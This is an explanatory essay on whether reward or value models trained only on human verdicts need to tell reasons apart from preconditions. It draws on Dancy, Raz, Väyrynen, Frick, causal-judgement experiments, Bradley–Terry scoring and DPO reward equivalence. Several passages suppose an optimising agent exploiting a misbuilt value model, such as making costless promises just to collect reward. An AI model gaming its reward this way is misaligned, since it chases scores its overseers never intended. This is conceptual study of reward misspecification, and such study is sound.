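# Does a value model that matches human judgements need to separate reasons from preconditions?

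## What are reasons and preconditions, and what does a value model learn?

A man promises his neighbour that he will rake her leaves. The promise is a *reason* for him to rake them, which means that it counts in favour of raking. It also matters that nobody forced him to promise and that he is able to rake, because if either were false, the promise would give him no reason to rake. These two facts are *preconditions*, which must hold for another fact to be a reason but do not themselves count in favour of the act.

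A *value model* is a function, usually a large neural network, that has learned from examples to score acts or outcomes as people would. Reward models are the main kind. A company that trains a chatbot can use a reward model to score the chatbot's answers, and the training then pushes the chatbot towards answers that score well. A value model learns from *verdicts*, which are people's judgements that an act is right, or wrong, or better than another. It does not learn from *role judgements*, which are judgements about the part a fact plays, such as that the promise is the man's reason and his health only a precondition. So a model might agree with people about nearly every promise and still treat the promise and the absence of force as playing the same role. Whether that would be a defect depends on what each role is and on what the training rewards.

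### Dancy's four roles

In the usual philosophical sense, a reason is a fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) uses T.M. Scanlon's phrase, "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way. It adds that such a fact helps to explain whether a person ought to do the thing, and that the person should consider it when deciding. One reason can outweigh another. For example, you have a reason to tell a joke if it is funny, but also a reason not to if it will embarrass someone. If the embarrassment matters more, the joke's being funny is still a reason to tell it, but not a strong enough one.

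The best-known account of preconditions is in the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's *Ethics Without Principles* (2004). His main example is a short argument about a promise, which Vorobej's *Hybrid Arguments and Moral Relevance* (2012) examines premise by premise. Applied to the leaves, the argument is that the man promised to rake, he did not promise under duress, he is able to rake, and there is no greater reason for him not to, so he ought to rake. Only the promise is a reason, which Dancy calls a "favourer". The absence of duress and the ability to rake are preconditions, which he calls "enablers".

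Dancy explains an enabler by what would follow in its absence, but Vorobej finds a slip in this wording. A promise stops being a reason if the premise that the promiser is able to keep it is false, but not if someone merely leaves that premise out of the argument. This small correction matters for anything that learns from text, because people who describe a promise rarely mention that nobody extorted it.

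Dancy also counts the absence of greater reasons against acting as an enabler, though of a different kind. Here it helps to define a precondition more strictly, as a fact without which another fact is no reason at all. The absence of greater reasons does not meet that definition. Suppose the man's daughter breaks her arm and he has to drive her to hospital. He now has a greater reason not to rake, but his promise still counts for something, which is why he might ring the neighbour to apologise. If she had extorted the promise, it would have given him no reason to rake.

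Väyrynen (2019), in *Reasons Why in Normative Explanation*, gives two arguments against counting the ability to rake as a reason to rake, one of which he takes from Dancy. If ability were a reason, people would have some reason to commit every atrocity within their power. And all the acts that anyone ought to do would have one reason in common, so anyone who learned that they ought to do something would already know part of why. Both consequences are hard to believe. Väyrynen compares ability to the dryness of a match, which lets striking light the match but doesn't itself cause it to light.

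Some preconditions apply to more reasons than others. Väyrynen calls ability a general enabler, because he holds that no fact can be a reason for a person to do what the person cannot do. The absence of duress is a specific enabler, since it affects whether the promise is a reason but doesn't affect the man's other reasons. If the neighbour is also ill and cannot rake for herself, her illness is a reason for him to rake whether or not he promised under duress. The same fact can also be a precondition in one case and a reason in another. For someone who has been paralysed for a while, the fact that he can now flex his arm may be a reason to flex it.

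Dancy's other two roles affect a reason's strength. If a woman is in trouble and needs help, that is a reason to help her. The fact that nobody else is around is not itself a reason, but it makes the reason stronger, so Dancy calls it an intensifier. The fact that the trouble is all her own fault makes the reason weaker, so he calls it an attenuator. Preconditions can look like an extreme case of the same thing, since a reason's strength falls to zero when they are not met, and Vorobej proposes treating enablers, intensifiers and attenuators as one relation. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, go further and include the preconditions in one larger "complete" reason. But the distinction does not depend on Dancy's wider philosophy. Chappell (2005), reviewing *Ethics without Principles*, rejects much of the book but still thinks Dancy is right that enablers and intensifiers are not themselves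 reasons.

### Holism

The distinction supports *holism* about reasons, the claim that a fact that is a reason in one context may be no reason in another, or may be a reason for the opposite conclusion. Dancy's *Moral Particularism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example about belief. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe that it is red. But suppose the viewer thinks he has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue. The red look is then a reason to believe that the thing is blue, and is no longer even a weak reason to believe that it is red. Reasons for action can also reverse. That an act is illegal is usually a reason against it, but it may be a reason in favour for someone protesting against a law that should not exist.

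A fact can even count both for and against an act in a single situation. In *Contours of the Practical Landscape*, McNaughton and Rawling imagine a visitor to Moscow on a bitter winter day. The cold is a reason to wear a coat, because a coat would prevent discomfort. It is also a reason to go without one, because that would impress the visitor's hosts. A different precondition makes the cold count in each direction. McNaughton and Rawling do limit their holism, though. They hold that if an act would cause someone undeserved harm, that fact always counts against it, even where it also counts in favour.

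If holism is true, a value model needs more than a fixed weight for each fact. A model that gave "promised" a constant bonus would misjudge extorted promises. It might not go wrong often, because many facts are what Dancy calls default reasons, which give a reason unless something prevents them. If promises are default reasons, we need to explain only the cases in which a promise gives no reason.

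A learned function could match moral judgements even if holism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports wide agreement that two cases cannot differ morally without differing in some non-moral fact. If so, some function maps a full description of the non-moral facts to the moral verdict. Whether a fact counts as a reason may also follow general rules. On one reading of Kant, a person's happiness counts in favour of an act whenever the happiness and the way of getting it are consistent with the moral law, and otherwise does not count at all. In this rule, happiness is the reason and consistency with the moral law is its precondition.

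However, both those who think morality needs principles and those who deny it refuse to call just any function from facts to verdicts a principle. Such a function might combine a huge number of separate cases, include irrelevant details and explain nothing. A value model is trained on a sample to learn a function from facts to verdicts, and it could presumably succeed by learning one that neither camp would accept as an account of why anything is right.

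### How developers train a value model

The standard recipe for a reward model starts with comparisons. A person reads a request and two responses to it, A and B, and picks the better one. Developers collect many thousands of these choices. They then take a neural network that reads a request and a response and puts out a single number, the score *r*, and fit it to the choices with a formula that goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. The formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers A to B:

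P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r(A)) gives 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))), so the probability depends only on the gap between the scores. A gap of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a gap of 1 about 73%, a gap of 2 about 88% and a gap of 3 about 95%. Adding ten points to every score would not change any prediction, so the scores have no natural zero. A positive score shows only that an act ranks above those with lower scores, not that it is right.

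Training adjusts the network's weights to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For each comparison in a batch, it raises the score of the response the person chose and lowers the score of the other, in proportion to the probability the model had given to the person choosing the other response. The adjustment is therefore proportional to 0.12 when the model gave the person's actual choice a probability of 88%, and to 0.73 when it gave that choice only 27%.

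A comparison contributes only that push, besides the texts themselves. If the person chose the response that advised the man to keep his promise, training shifts the network's weights so that this response scores higher. The shift works through whatever features of the text the network was already responding to, which might be the promise, the neighbour's illness, or a polite tone. Over many comparisons, the features that predict people's choices should come to affect the score more than those that do not. It is harder to say whether we can ever tell from the choices which of the predictive facts was the *reason*.

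Developers test the model on comparisons they set aside before training. They usually measure accuracy, the share of these pairs in which the model gives the higher score to the response that the person chose. Accuracy is the most common form of *behavioural fidelity*, the rate at which a value model's outputs agree with human judgements on a stated set of cases. For models that label single acts as right or wrong, behavioural fidelity is the share of labels that match the human labels.

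Perfect accuracy is an unrealistic target because people disagree. If 80% of people prefer A in every pair of a test set, a model that always picks A will agree with a randomly chosen person 80% of the time, and no model can do better. Two randomly chosen people will agree only 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). A model can therefore match a person's verdicts more often than another person would, but we learn little from this about how the model reached its verdicts.

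The measure contains no role judgements because the records contain none. Each record holds a request, two responses and a choice. If two people both prefer the advice to rake, one because of the promise and the other because the neighbour is ill, their records are identical. A model that scores the advice higher matches both records, whether the promise, the illness or the polite tone raised its score.

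Accuracy is also an average, so rare cases hardly affect it. Suppose that the right answer to one held-out comparison in 500 depends on a promise having been extorted. A model that got every one of these wrong would lose 0.2 percentage points. The definition measures accuracy "on a stated set of cases", so the result depends on which cases are chosen. Accuracy on a test set full of comparisons that depend on preconditions would show much more about whether a model handles them correctly.

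### Two views, and three claims about structure

On the *deflationary view*, a value model is good enough if its verdicts closely match the ones people would give, whatever its structure. People want the model for its verdicts, so if those match, "having the right reasons" is not a further feature worth adding. This is particularly so if people's own judgements about what counts as a reason and what counts as a precondition turn out to be unsteady.

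On the *structural view*, a value model is reliable beyond its training cases only if it gives facts the roles they have in human judgement. Its supporters are concerned with out-of-distribution cases, which are of a kind the training data did not cover, and with optimisation pressure. Under optimisation pressure, a system searches hard for the responses the value model scores highest, and it may find just those on which a wrongly built model and a human judge disagree.

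"Structure" can mean two things here. A model has *explicit structure* if it contains separate components or labels for reasons and preconditions. It has *functional structure* if it treats the two differently across possible inputs, however it does so internally. An invented example shows what the functional kind comes to. Let a promise add to the score for raking according to how serious it is: 0.5 for a trivial promise, 2 for an ordinary one, 5 for a solemn one. A "gated" model counts that amount if the promise was free and nothing if it was not. An "additive" model always counts the promise, and subtracts 2 whenever there was duress. With the score for not raking fixed at zero, the formula gives these probabilities that a person would prefer raking:

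| Case | Gated model | Additive model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary promise, free | 88% | 88% |
| Ordinary promise, extorted | 50% | 50% |
| Solemn promise, free | 99% | 99% |
| Solemn promise, extorted | 50% | 95% |
| Trivial promise, extorted | 50% | 18% |

The gated model treats freedom from duress as a precondition, while the additive model treats duress as a reason against raking, with its own fixed weight. The two models give indistinguishable outputs on ordinary promises. When a solemn promise is extorted, the additive model gives a probability near 1 that the man should rake. When a trivial promise is extorted, it scores raking lower than if he had made no promise. Both models would have the same fidelity on a test set without these two extorted cases.

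Three claims tend to run together in this debate, and they need separate evidence.

- A reliable value model needs explicit structure. This is a claim about design, and the strongest of the three. A neural network could behave like the gated model through thousands of small weights, with no part that anyone could point to as the duress switch. Explicit components do not guarantee the behaviour either, since a model could list reasons and preconditions in one place and compute its score from something else.
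- A reliable value model needs functional structure. This is the claim that the structural view has to defend, and it concerns only how the scores change as the facts change. A model that matched people on every possible case would have functional structure automatically, so far as roles show up in verdicts at all. The two views therefore come apart only because every real test covers a small part of the possible cases.
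- Developers must train a model on reasons, and not just on verdicts, for it to acquire either kind of structure. This is a claim about learning, and it could be false even if reliability does require functional structure. Enough comparisons of the right sort, with solemn and trivial promises both free and extorted, might teach a network to gate without anyone ever mentioning a reason. Training on people's stated reasons might, for its part, produce a model that writes well about duress and scores extorted promises just as it did before.

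## Do people's own judgements separate reasons from preconditions?

On the structural view, a value model should give facts the roles they have in human judgement, which makes sense only if human judgement gives them roles. Several philosophers think Dancy's distinction between reasons and preconditions is unnecessary or impossible to draw. Psychologists have long argued over a similar distinction between causes and the conditions that let causes work. If people do not separate reasons from preconditions, or separate them differently each time they are asked, a model can ignore the distinction without misrepresenting their judgement.

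### Is the precondition part of the reason?

In *Reasons*, Raz imagines two people discussing why a man collapsed. One says the reason was the heat wave, and the other replies that he would not have collapsed if it had been less humid. Raz thinks they are giving the same explanation and differ only about which parts of it are worth mentioning. If the second speaker had said instead that a bullet hit the man, their explanations would have been rivals. In a footnote, Raz extends this to reasons for action. On his view, if one neighbour says that someone should rake because he promised, and another says that he should rake because he promised freely, they are citing smaller and larger parts of one "complete reason".

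Raz is wary of the term. He doubts that any explanation is complete, since someone can always usefully add to it. He also accepts that a full explanation of why someone ought to do something contains elements that are not reasons for doing it, such as the statement that the explanation has left out nothing relevant. That statement is close to Dancy's premise that there is no greater reason against acting. Raz's view therefore allows for facts that matter to a verdict without counting in favour of the act, although he does not sort them into kinds.

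Hooker (2007), in *Moral particularism and the real world*, suggests that the distinction is unnecessary. According to Vorobej, Hooker redescribes some of Dancy's cases as having one complex reason, where Dancy finds a reason and something else, and others as having two or more independent reasons of the same kind.

These redescriptions lead to different value models. If the man's reason to rake is the fact that he freely promised, the result is the gated model. If the promise is a reason to rake and duress is an independent reason not to, the result is the additive model, which gives the wrong scores when a solemn promise was extorted. The scores therefore depend heavily on whether duress cancels the promise or merely weighs against it, but not on whether the reason is the promise (Dancy) or the free promise (Raz).

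In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dancy argues against the idea of one complex reason by describing how such a reason would grow. Someone claims that a promise is always a reason to act. A critic mentions promises to do something immoral, so the claimant adds that the act must not be immoral. The critic mentions duress, and the claimant adds a condition for that too. If this ever stops, Dancy argues, the claimant has an "elaborate guarantee" that there is a reason somewhere inside it, rather than a reason. The promise is still the only thing that counts in favour of raking. Dancy also sees no good argument that a fact needs such a guarantee before it can be a reason.

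This will mostly persuade people who already see a difference between counting in favour of an action and making something else count in favour of it. Väyrynen's argument about atrocities doesn't help much either. Someone who treats ability as one part of a complete reason can accept the argument, because a person who is merely able to commit an atrocity has only that part of a reason to commit one.

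Hooker (2013), in his *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Dancy, reports a point by A.W. Price that helps explain why Dancy insists on separating reasons from preconditions. If preconditions were part of a reason's content, it would be less plausible that further information could always cancel or reverse the reason, and this variability is the core of Dancy's holism. Hooker also reports Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge's worry that one of Dancy's arguments threatens his own distinction between values and the conditions that enable them. Dancy argues that if we have reason to preserve a valuable whole, every part the whole needs must itself have value. But we can also have reason to protect a precondition, and Dancy does not conclude that preconditions are valuable.

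Tsu, in *Reason Holism, Individuation and Embeddedness*, denies that we can separate reasons from preconditions. That a statement is a lie usually counts against making it, but in a bluffing game it may count in favour. Dancy treats the game as an enabler rather than part of the reason, because a lie can occur with or without a game. Tsu replies that if we pick out the lie independently of its setting, it is not plausibly still a reason. This does not seem enough to show that the two roles are the same. The rules of chess make a piece of wood a bishop without being a piece themselves, and a setting can likewise make something a reason without being part of that reason. Tsu's point is a stronger objection to a survey that lists features one at a time and asks people whether each is a reason, since on his view that question has no good answer.

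Vorobej replaces enabling and intensifying with a single relation, *supplementation*. One premise supplements another if it is irrelevant to the conclusion on its own, the other is relevant on its own, and the two together support the conclusion more strongly than the relevant one does alone. The absence of duress supplements the promise because it removes one way the promise could fail to support raking. Reasons still have a role of their own on this account.

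Vorobej also allows that "my promise was not given under duress" might be a reason, since the sentence mentions a promise. He says the choice of reading doesn't affect his argument. It would matter to anyone collecting role judgements, because a small change of wording can turn the textbook example of a precondition into a reason.

Väyrynen defends preconditions by trying to fit them into the philosopher Bradford Skow's general theory of explanation, which seems to have no place for them. Skow holds that a complete answer to a why-question lists all the reasons why and nothing else, and, at least initially, that these reasons are either causes or grounds. (A ground is a fact that makes another fact hold, as faster-moving molecules make a room warmer.) The man's ability to rake is not a reason why he ought to rake, so it needs some other place in the theory.

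Perhaps being able to keep a promise is a reason why *the promise is a reason*. Skow similarly calls oxygen a reason why striking a match is a reason why it lit. Väyrynen objects that two things can enable each other but can't cause or ground each other. In an example he borrows from Shlomit Cohen, the footballers Bale and Ronaldo each enable the other to be a good forward. A better candidate for why the promise is a reason is that promising creates a legitimate expectation.

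Skow also allows for partial answers. If someone asks who came to the party, "two people whose names begin with J" is a partial answer because it rules out some possible guest lists. But the man's ability to rake is compatible with every explanation of why he ought to rake, so it isn't even a partial answer. That leaves the option that ability is a background assumption of the question. This may work for ability, but Väyrynen doubts that it works for every precondition. Someone can ask why the pleasure of an experience makes it good without assuming that the pleasure isn't vicious. He tentatively concludes that some preconditions belong in the complete explanation of why a fact is a reason, although they are not themselves reasons of any kind.

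Väyrynen asks only that a theory allow for preconditions *if* there are any. A utilitarian who thinks that vicious pleasures count as much as any others does not need the precondition that a pleasure not be vicious. So the argument gives some grounds to think that preconditions would be hard to reduce to reasons, but we need experiments to show that people's judgements contain them.

### How people tell causes from conditions

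An investigator explaining a plane crash will mention a faulty component but not gravity. Cheng and Novick (1991) point out in *Causes versus enabling conditions* that the crash would not have happened if either had been absent. Both have the same logical relation to the crash, so necessity and sufficiency cannot explain why people call only the faulty component the cause. John Stuart Mill thought the choice was capricious, but later writers have looked for a system in it.

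The legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré proposed that people call the abnormal factor the cause. Oxygen is usually only a condition of a fire, but it can be the cause in a laboratory that takes precautions to keep it out. Other writers explain the choice by what is worth saying in a conversation. An adult who asks about a crash already knows about gravity and doesn't need it mentioned, but a child might.

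Cheng and Novick think that people compare events. The context picks out a set of events, such as ordinary flights, and people consider how much a factor changes the probability of the effect within that set:

contrast = P(effect, given the factor) − P(effect, given no factor)

A faulty component makes a crash much more likely than on flights without one. Gravity is present on every flight, so there are no flights without it to compare, and people treat it as a condition.

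These accounts agree on most everyday cases but differ on some constructed ones. Suppose that every plane in a fleet has the same design flaw, and people compare the flight that crashed with the fleet's other flights. The flaw is abnormal in that it falls short of an ideal, so it is a cause on one version of the normality account. But it is also constant across the flights, so it is a condition on Cheng and Novick's account.

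On each account, the label depends not only on the facts of the case but also on what is usual, what the listener knows, or which events people compare. Väyrynen notices the same thing about reasons. If we know that Sue promised to rake the leaves and someone asks why that means she ought to rake them, it can be appropriate to answer that she is able to. This makes it harder to collect role judgements and train a model on them, because the answers may vary with who is asking. The variation is weaker evidence against the roles themselves, because people can mention different facts to different listeners and still agree about what would happen if one of those facts were false.

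Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird argue in *Causes, enablers, and the law* that causes and enablers differ in meaning, whatever the context. In one of their stories, Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush. Just as it is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it, and the fire burns down a neighbour's house. Given the cigarette, there is a fire if Laura throws the petrol, and if she doesn't, there may still be a fire for some other reason. Without the cigarette, there is no fire whether she throws the petrol or not. The enabler (the cigarette) is therefore necessary for the outcome, and the cause (the petrol) is sufficient for it once the enabler is in place.

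The researchers wrote six stories like this and ran three experiments with 86 students in total, 80 of them women. The students used five-point scales to rate how far a person had caused the outcome rather than enabled it, how responsible the person was, how long a prison sentence the person should get, and how much the person should pay in damages.

| Experiment | Students | What each student rated |
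|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34 | Only the causers or only the enablers |
| 2 | 20 | The causers in three stories and the enablers in three others |
| 3 | 32 | Versions of each story that mentioned only one of the two people |

In all three experiments, the students rated causers higher than enablers on all four scales (p < .001 each time). In the first two, the order in which a story described the two people did not reliably affect whether students saw a person as a cause or an enabler. The main exception was a story about faulty brakes, where students in Experiment 1 did not consistently tell the causer from the enabler. The researchers rewrote the story, and the difference appeared in the later experiments.

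Ordinary people can therefore distinguish causing from enabling, and their verdicts about punishment follow that distinction. But I would not take this as strong evidence about reasons and preconditions. The students were told in the question that to cause is to "bring about" an outcome and to enable is to "make it possible", so they may have used a distinction they would not have drawn unprompted. Some of the difference in blame and punishment might also come from what the people in the stories intended rather than from their causal roles. In the fire story, Laura acts deliberately. In another story, a man invites someone into a lift shaft that he knows is empty, while the contractor who left the shaft open was merely negligent.

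The two distinctions also differ. Mary's cigarette enabled the fire, but it also counts against her, and Frosch and colleagues suggest that enablers take some of the responsibility that would otherwise fall on the causer. A precondition in Dancy's sense does not count for or against anything. Testing his distinction directly would require asking people which facts count in favour of raking and which merely have to hold.

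### Do stated reasons produce verdicts?

None of these experiments measured whether people agree about which considerations are reasons and which are preconditions as much as they agree about verdicts. A disagreement between Dancy and Vorobej weakly suggests that they don't, though two philosophers are an unrepresentative sample. Both think that an extorted promise gives no reason to act, but they disagree about the role of the absence of duress. If they are typical, a value model would have less consistent judgements to match on roles than on verdicts, which favours the deflationary view.

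*Moral dumbfounding*, in which people keep a verdict they cannot justify, seems to favour it too. In *Moral Dumbfounding*, Jonathan Haidt, Fredrik Björklund and Scott Murphy (2000) told students about Julie and Mark, an adult brother and sister who have sex once, use two forms of contraception, keep it secret and feel closer afterwards. Most students thought this was wrong. When they mentioned the risk of birth defects or emotional harm, an interviewer reminded them that the story ruled it out, and many dropped that reason but still thought the act was wrong.

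A student who drops her point about birth defects when reminded of the contraception is handling a precondition correctly, because the risk counts against the act only if pregnancy is possible. But she does not change her verdict, so the risk was apparently not what supported it. A model trained to base verdicts on stated reasons would wrongly predict that she would change her mind.

Later work makes this less clear. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Edward Royzman, Kwanwoo Kim and Robert Leeman found that many people did not believe the siblings' act was harmless. These people had a reason for their verdict all along but had failed to convince the interviewer. Once the researchers allowed for this, hardly anyone still fitted the description of dumbfounding.

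I find a result from Fiery Cushman, Liane Young and Marc Hauser's *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment* (2006) more informative. They asked people to judge closely matched cases of harm and then justify the differences between their verdicts. Participants judged harm by action to be worse than harm by omission, and they could generally say so. They also judged harm intended as a means to be worse than harm merely foreseen as a side effect, but they generally did not mention this difference when justifying their verdicts.

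This supports the deflationary view's preference for verdicts over explanations as training material. But it also suggests that human judgement has a structure for a model to match, even where people cannot describe it. We would find that structure by changing one fact at a time and seeing how the verdicts change. In Dancy's example, the discovery of a gun in the butler's cupboard is a reason to think him guilty, provided that nobody seems to have planted it there. If someone does seem to have planted it, the same discovery is a reason to think him innocent. A person could reveal this pattern just by saying how suspicious the butler looks in each version, without having heard of a precondition.

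## Can a record of verdicts show which fact is the reason?

We can learn how people's verdicts change with the facts without asking anyone about reasons. But this pattern might not show which fact is the reason and which is the precondition. Suppose that the man ought to rake the leaves exactly when he promised to rake them and nobody put him under duress. There are four possible cases:

| Did he promise? | Was he free from duress? | Ought he to rake? |
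|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | No | No |
| No | Yes | No |
| No | No | No |

(In the last case, someone threatened him but he refused to promise.) If the two facts swap roles, the second and third rows trade places and the table of verdicts is unchanged. So the table fits Dancy's view that the promise is the reason to rake and freedom from duress is its precondition, but it fits equally well with the odd view that freedom from duress is the reason and the promise is its precondition. More verdicts of this kind wouldn't help, because the four rows already cover every combination of the two facts.

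Verdicts that involve other reasons can sometimes break the symmetry. Suppose, leaving duress aside, that the man ought to rake if he is able to and either he promised or the neighbour is ill. If he is able to rake but hasn't promised, her illness is enough to require it. If he promised but isn't able to rake, her illness makes no difference. Ability and the promise are therefore no longer interchangeable, and a record of verdicts can show that every reason to rake depends on ability.

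Even then, someone could insist that ability is the reason and that its precondition is that he promised or she is ill, and the verdicts would be the same. Väyrynen objected that all the acts anyone ought to do would then have a reason in common, but that objection relies on a judgement about reasons, not on verdicts. Freedom from duress is harder to separate from the promise, because it affects only the promise. However many independent reasons we add to the table, those two facts could still swap roles as reason and precondition without changing the verdicts.

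Someone building a value model doesn't need to worry about any of this as long as the scores are the same under both descriptions. The problem arises when models give different scores but agree on every comparison people were asked to make.

### Ten costless promises

Consider the man before he has promised anything. Raking would keep his word only if he had given it, so at this stage giving his word is a precondition of a later reason to rake. Three things can happen, and two invented models score them as follows, leaving out any benefit to the neighbour:

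| Outcome | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| He makes no promise (N) | 0 | 0 |
| He makes a promise and keeps it (K) | 0 | 1 |
| He makes a promise and breaks it (B) | −1 | 0 |

Model 1 penalises broken promises, and model 2 rewards kept ones. Both score keeping a promise (K) one point above breaking it (B), so both give a probability of 0.73 that a person prefers K to B. If people only compare keeping a promise with breaking it, their choices will fit both models equally well.

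Suppose that an agent can make ten promises, that making and keeping them takes no effort or resources, and that the scores add up. If it makes and keeps all ten, it gains 0 points under model 1 and 10 under model 2. An agent that maximises model 2's score will therefore make all ten in order to keep them, and would make more if it could, while an agent that maximises model 1's score gains nothing by making any. If the agent breaks all ten promises, it loses 10 points under model 1 but none under model 2, which scores a broken promise no lower than a promise never made.

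Most people seem to side with model 1. Frick (2020), in *Conditional reasons and the procreation asymmetry*, explains why by comparing promises with having children, a comparison he developed in his doctoral thesis, *'Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People'* (2014). The procreation asymmetry is the view that we have a strong moral reason not to create someone whose life would be miserable, but no moral reason to create someone just because their life would be happy. Similarly, Frick thinks most of us believe that we have a reason not to make a promise we won't be able to keep, but no reason to make one just because we will be able to keep it. On this view, B should score below N and K should score the same as N, and model 2 gets both wrong.

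According to Frick, a promise gives someone a claim on what the promiser does, and any reason to keep the promise depends on that claim. If you promise to walk a friend's dog tomorrow, you will either meet the standard your promise sets or fail it. If you make no promise, the standard doesn't apply to you, so you don't fail it. Frick finds the same pattern outside morality. A climber without a working oxygen mask has a reason not to climb Everest, but having one is not in itself a reason to climb.

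Model 2 treats kept promises as something to produce more of. If a value works like that, Frick argues, a reason to increase it among the people who already have it is also a reason to create new people who will have it. He thinks this is absurd for many values. We want people to treat one another justly, but we don't think we should create more people so that they can do the same.

Frick also considers two ways to state a conditional reason. On a "narrow-scope" reading, if you make a promise, you have a reason to keep it. On a "wide-scope" reading, you have a reason to make the conditional "if you promise, you keep the promise" true. The narrow-scope reading ranks K above B once you have promised and doesn't rank N, so it fits both models. You go against the wide-scope reason only if you promise and then don't keep the promise, which is outcome B. This fits model 1, which penalizes B and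 treats N and K alike.

Frick prefers the wide reading because the narrow one can't explain why you should avoid making a promise you are certain to break. He adds two rules for deriving a plain reason from the conditional. If you can no longer undo the promise, you have a reason to keep it. If you can't keep it, you have a reason not to make it. Neither rule gives you a reason to make a promise because you would keep it.

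Philosophers dispute how much of this carries over to creating people. Aaron (2022) argues in the *Southern Journal of Philosophy* that promises and justice are poor analogies for procreation. In *Frick's Defence of the Procreation Asymmetry*, Bykvist and Campbell (2025) say they think Frick's account is more plausible than earlier ones but have reservations about how it explains the asymmetry. *Against Conditional Beneficence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Frick confuses two distinctions when he contrasts reasons that concern states of affairs with reasons that concern individuals. But the case for model 1 needs only Frick's claim about promises, which someone can accept while rejecting his claims about children.

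### What comparisons within one prompt leave open

The two models are an example of a general result about reward models. The first section noted that adding the same number to every score changes no prediction. Developers normally ask people to compare two responses to the same request, or prompt, so we can even add a different number to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction.

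Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, state this precisely. They write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x, and call two reward functions r and r′ equivalent if

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + f(x)

for some function f that depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards give the same probability for every comparison within a prompt. The proof is short. Putting r′ into the Bradley–Terry formula multiplies every term, top and bottom, by exp(f(x)), which then cancels.

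In the leaves example, suppose the prompt specifies whether the man has promised and the response describes what he does. Subtracting model 1's scores from model 2's gives 0 for N, 1 for K and 1 for B. The models therefore differ only by a function of the prompt, which is 0 if he has not promised and 1 if he has. The comparisons would fit equally well if a kept promise scored any number *c* and a broken one scored *c* − 1. In model 1 *c* is 0, and in model 2 it is 1. If *c* were −3, an agent would avoid all promises, including those it was sure to keep.

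A record of choices within prompts contains no information about *c*, but a trained model has to output some number. Rafailov and colleagues mention one convention, which is to shift the scores so that they average zero for each prompt. If the data contain as many kept promises as broken ones, K scores 0.5 and B scores −0.5. If they contain four kept promises for every broken one, K scores 0.2 and B scores −0.8. The score for making and keeping a promise would then depend on how often the promises in the data were broken, which has nothing to do with whether anyone should make one. Developers adopted this convention to reduce the variance of the scores, and it does so whatever the true value of *c*.

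The method in the paper's title makes a different choice. Direct preference optimisation trains a chatbot on people's choices without first building a separate reward model. As *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, developers can work back from the best chatbot for a given reward to the reward itself. The starting point is a formula for how often that chatbot gives each response:

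π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Here π_ref is the chatbot before this stage of training, β sets how strongly training discourages it from departing from its earlier behaviour, and Z(x) makes the probabilities for each prompt add up to one. Rearranging gives the reward as β · log(π / π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The method drops this second term. If the original chatbot advised keeping and breaking a promise equally often, and β is 1, the implied scores are about 0.38 for K and −0.62 for B. These scores correspond to another value of *c* that people's choices also did not determine.

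Rafailov and colleagues also prove that equivalent rewards produce the same best chatbot, because adding f(x) multiplies the top of the formula and Z(x) by the same amount. With β at 1 and the same starting point, training on either model 1 or model 2 would produce a chatbot that advises keeping the promise 73% of the time. With β at 0.5, the figure would be 88% for both.

This supports the deflationary view. If a system only responds to prompts that someone else has chosen, it makes no difference whether its reward model resembles model 1 or model 2. But the proof takes the prompts as given, so it doesn't cover an agent that affects which prompts it will face by deciding whether to make the promise.

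### Which properties matter, and how they matter

The scores in these examples come from a particular formula, but a similar gap exists between plain verdicts and the moral theories behind them. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, represent a moral theory's verdicts by listing which options are permissible in each context, and they call this the theory's "deontic content". To explain the verdicts, they add a function N, which specifies the properties that matter in each context, and a relation, written ⊵ here, which holds between two sets of properties when the first weighs at least as much as the second.

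To find out whether an option x is permissible in a context C, we list the properties of x that matter there, which gives a set N(x, C). We do the same for every other available option y. The option x is permissible if

N(x, C) ⊵ N(y, C) for every available y.

For a utilitarian, the only properties that matter are amounts of total welfare, and a larger amount outweighs a smaller one. An option that produces 15 units of welfare therefore beats one that produces 10.

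The same verdicts can come from different choices of N and ⊵. For example, ethical egoism, the theory that everyone should do what is best for themselves, has two versions. In one, Ann's welfare matters when Ann is choosing and Bob's welfare matters when Bob is choosing. In the other, the same property, the chooser's own welfare, matters whoever is choosing. Dietrich and List call this the "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", by analogy with W. V. Quine's claim that rival scientific theories can fit all the same observations. Whether such differences matter is disputed, but Dietrich and List think they matter to anyone who cares about reasons.

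Their framework can describe the free promise in at least two ways. In the first, the context determines which properties matter. If the man promised freely, it matters whether an option does what he said he would do, but if he promised under duress, it doesn't, and he may rake or not. On this description, freedom from duress is a precondition because it determines whether another property counts.

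In the second, the same two properties matter in every context: that the option does what he said he would do, and that he was free from duress when he promised. The verdict then depends on how sets of these properties are weighed against each other. If he was free, raking has both properties and not raking has only the second, and the pair outweighs the second alone. If he was under duress, raking has only the first property and not raking has neither, and these two sets tie. Every verdict is the same as before, but freedom from duress is now one of the properties that matter, whereas before it only determined whether doing what he said mattered.

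Dietrich and List prove that this rewriting is always possible for theories that fit their framework. If context changes which properties matter in a theory, another theory gives exactly the same verdicts with a fixed list of properties, though the list may have to include facts about the context, as in the second description of the promise. So verdicts alone can never show that a fact determines what matters without being one of the things that matter. A fact with that role is close to what Dancy means by an enabler.

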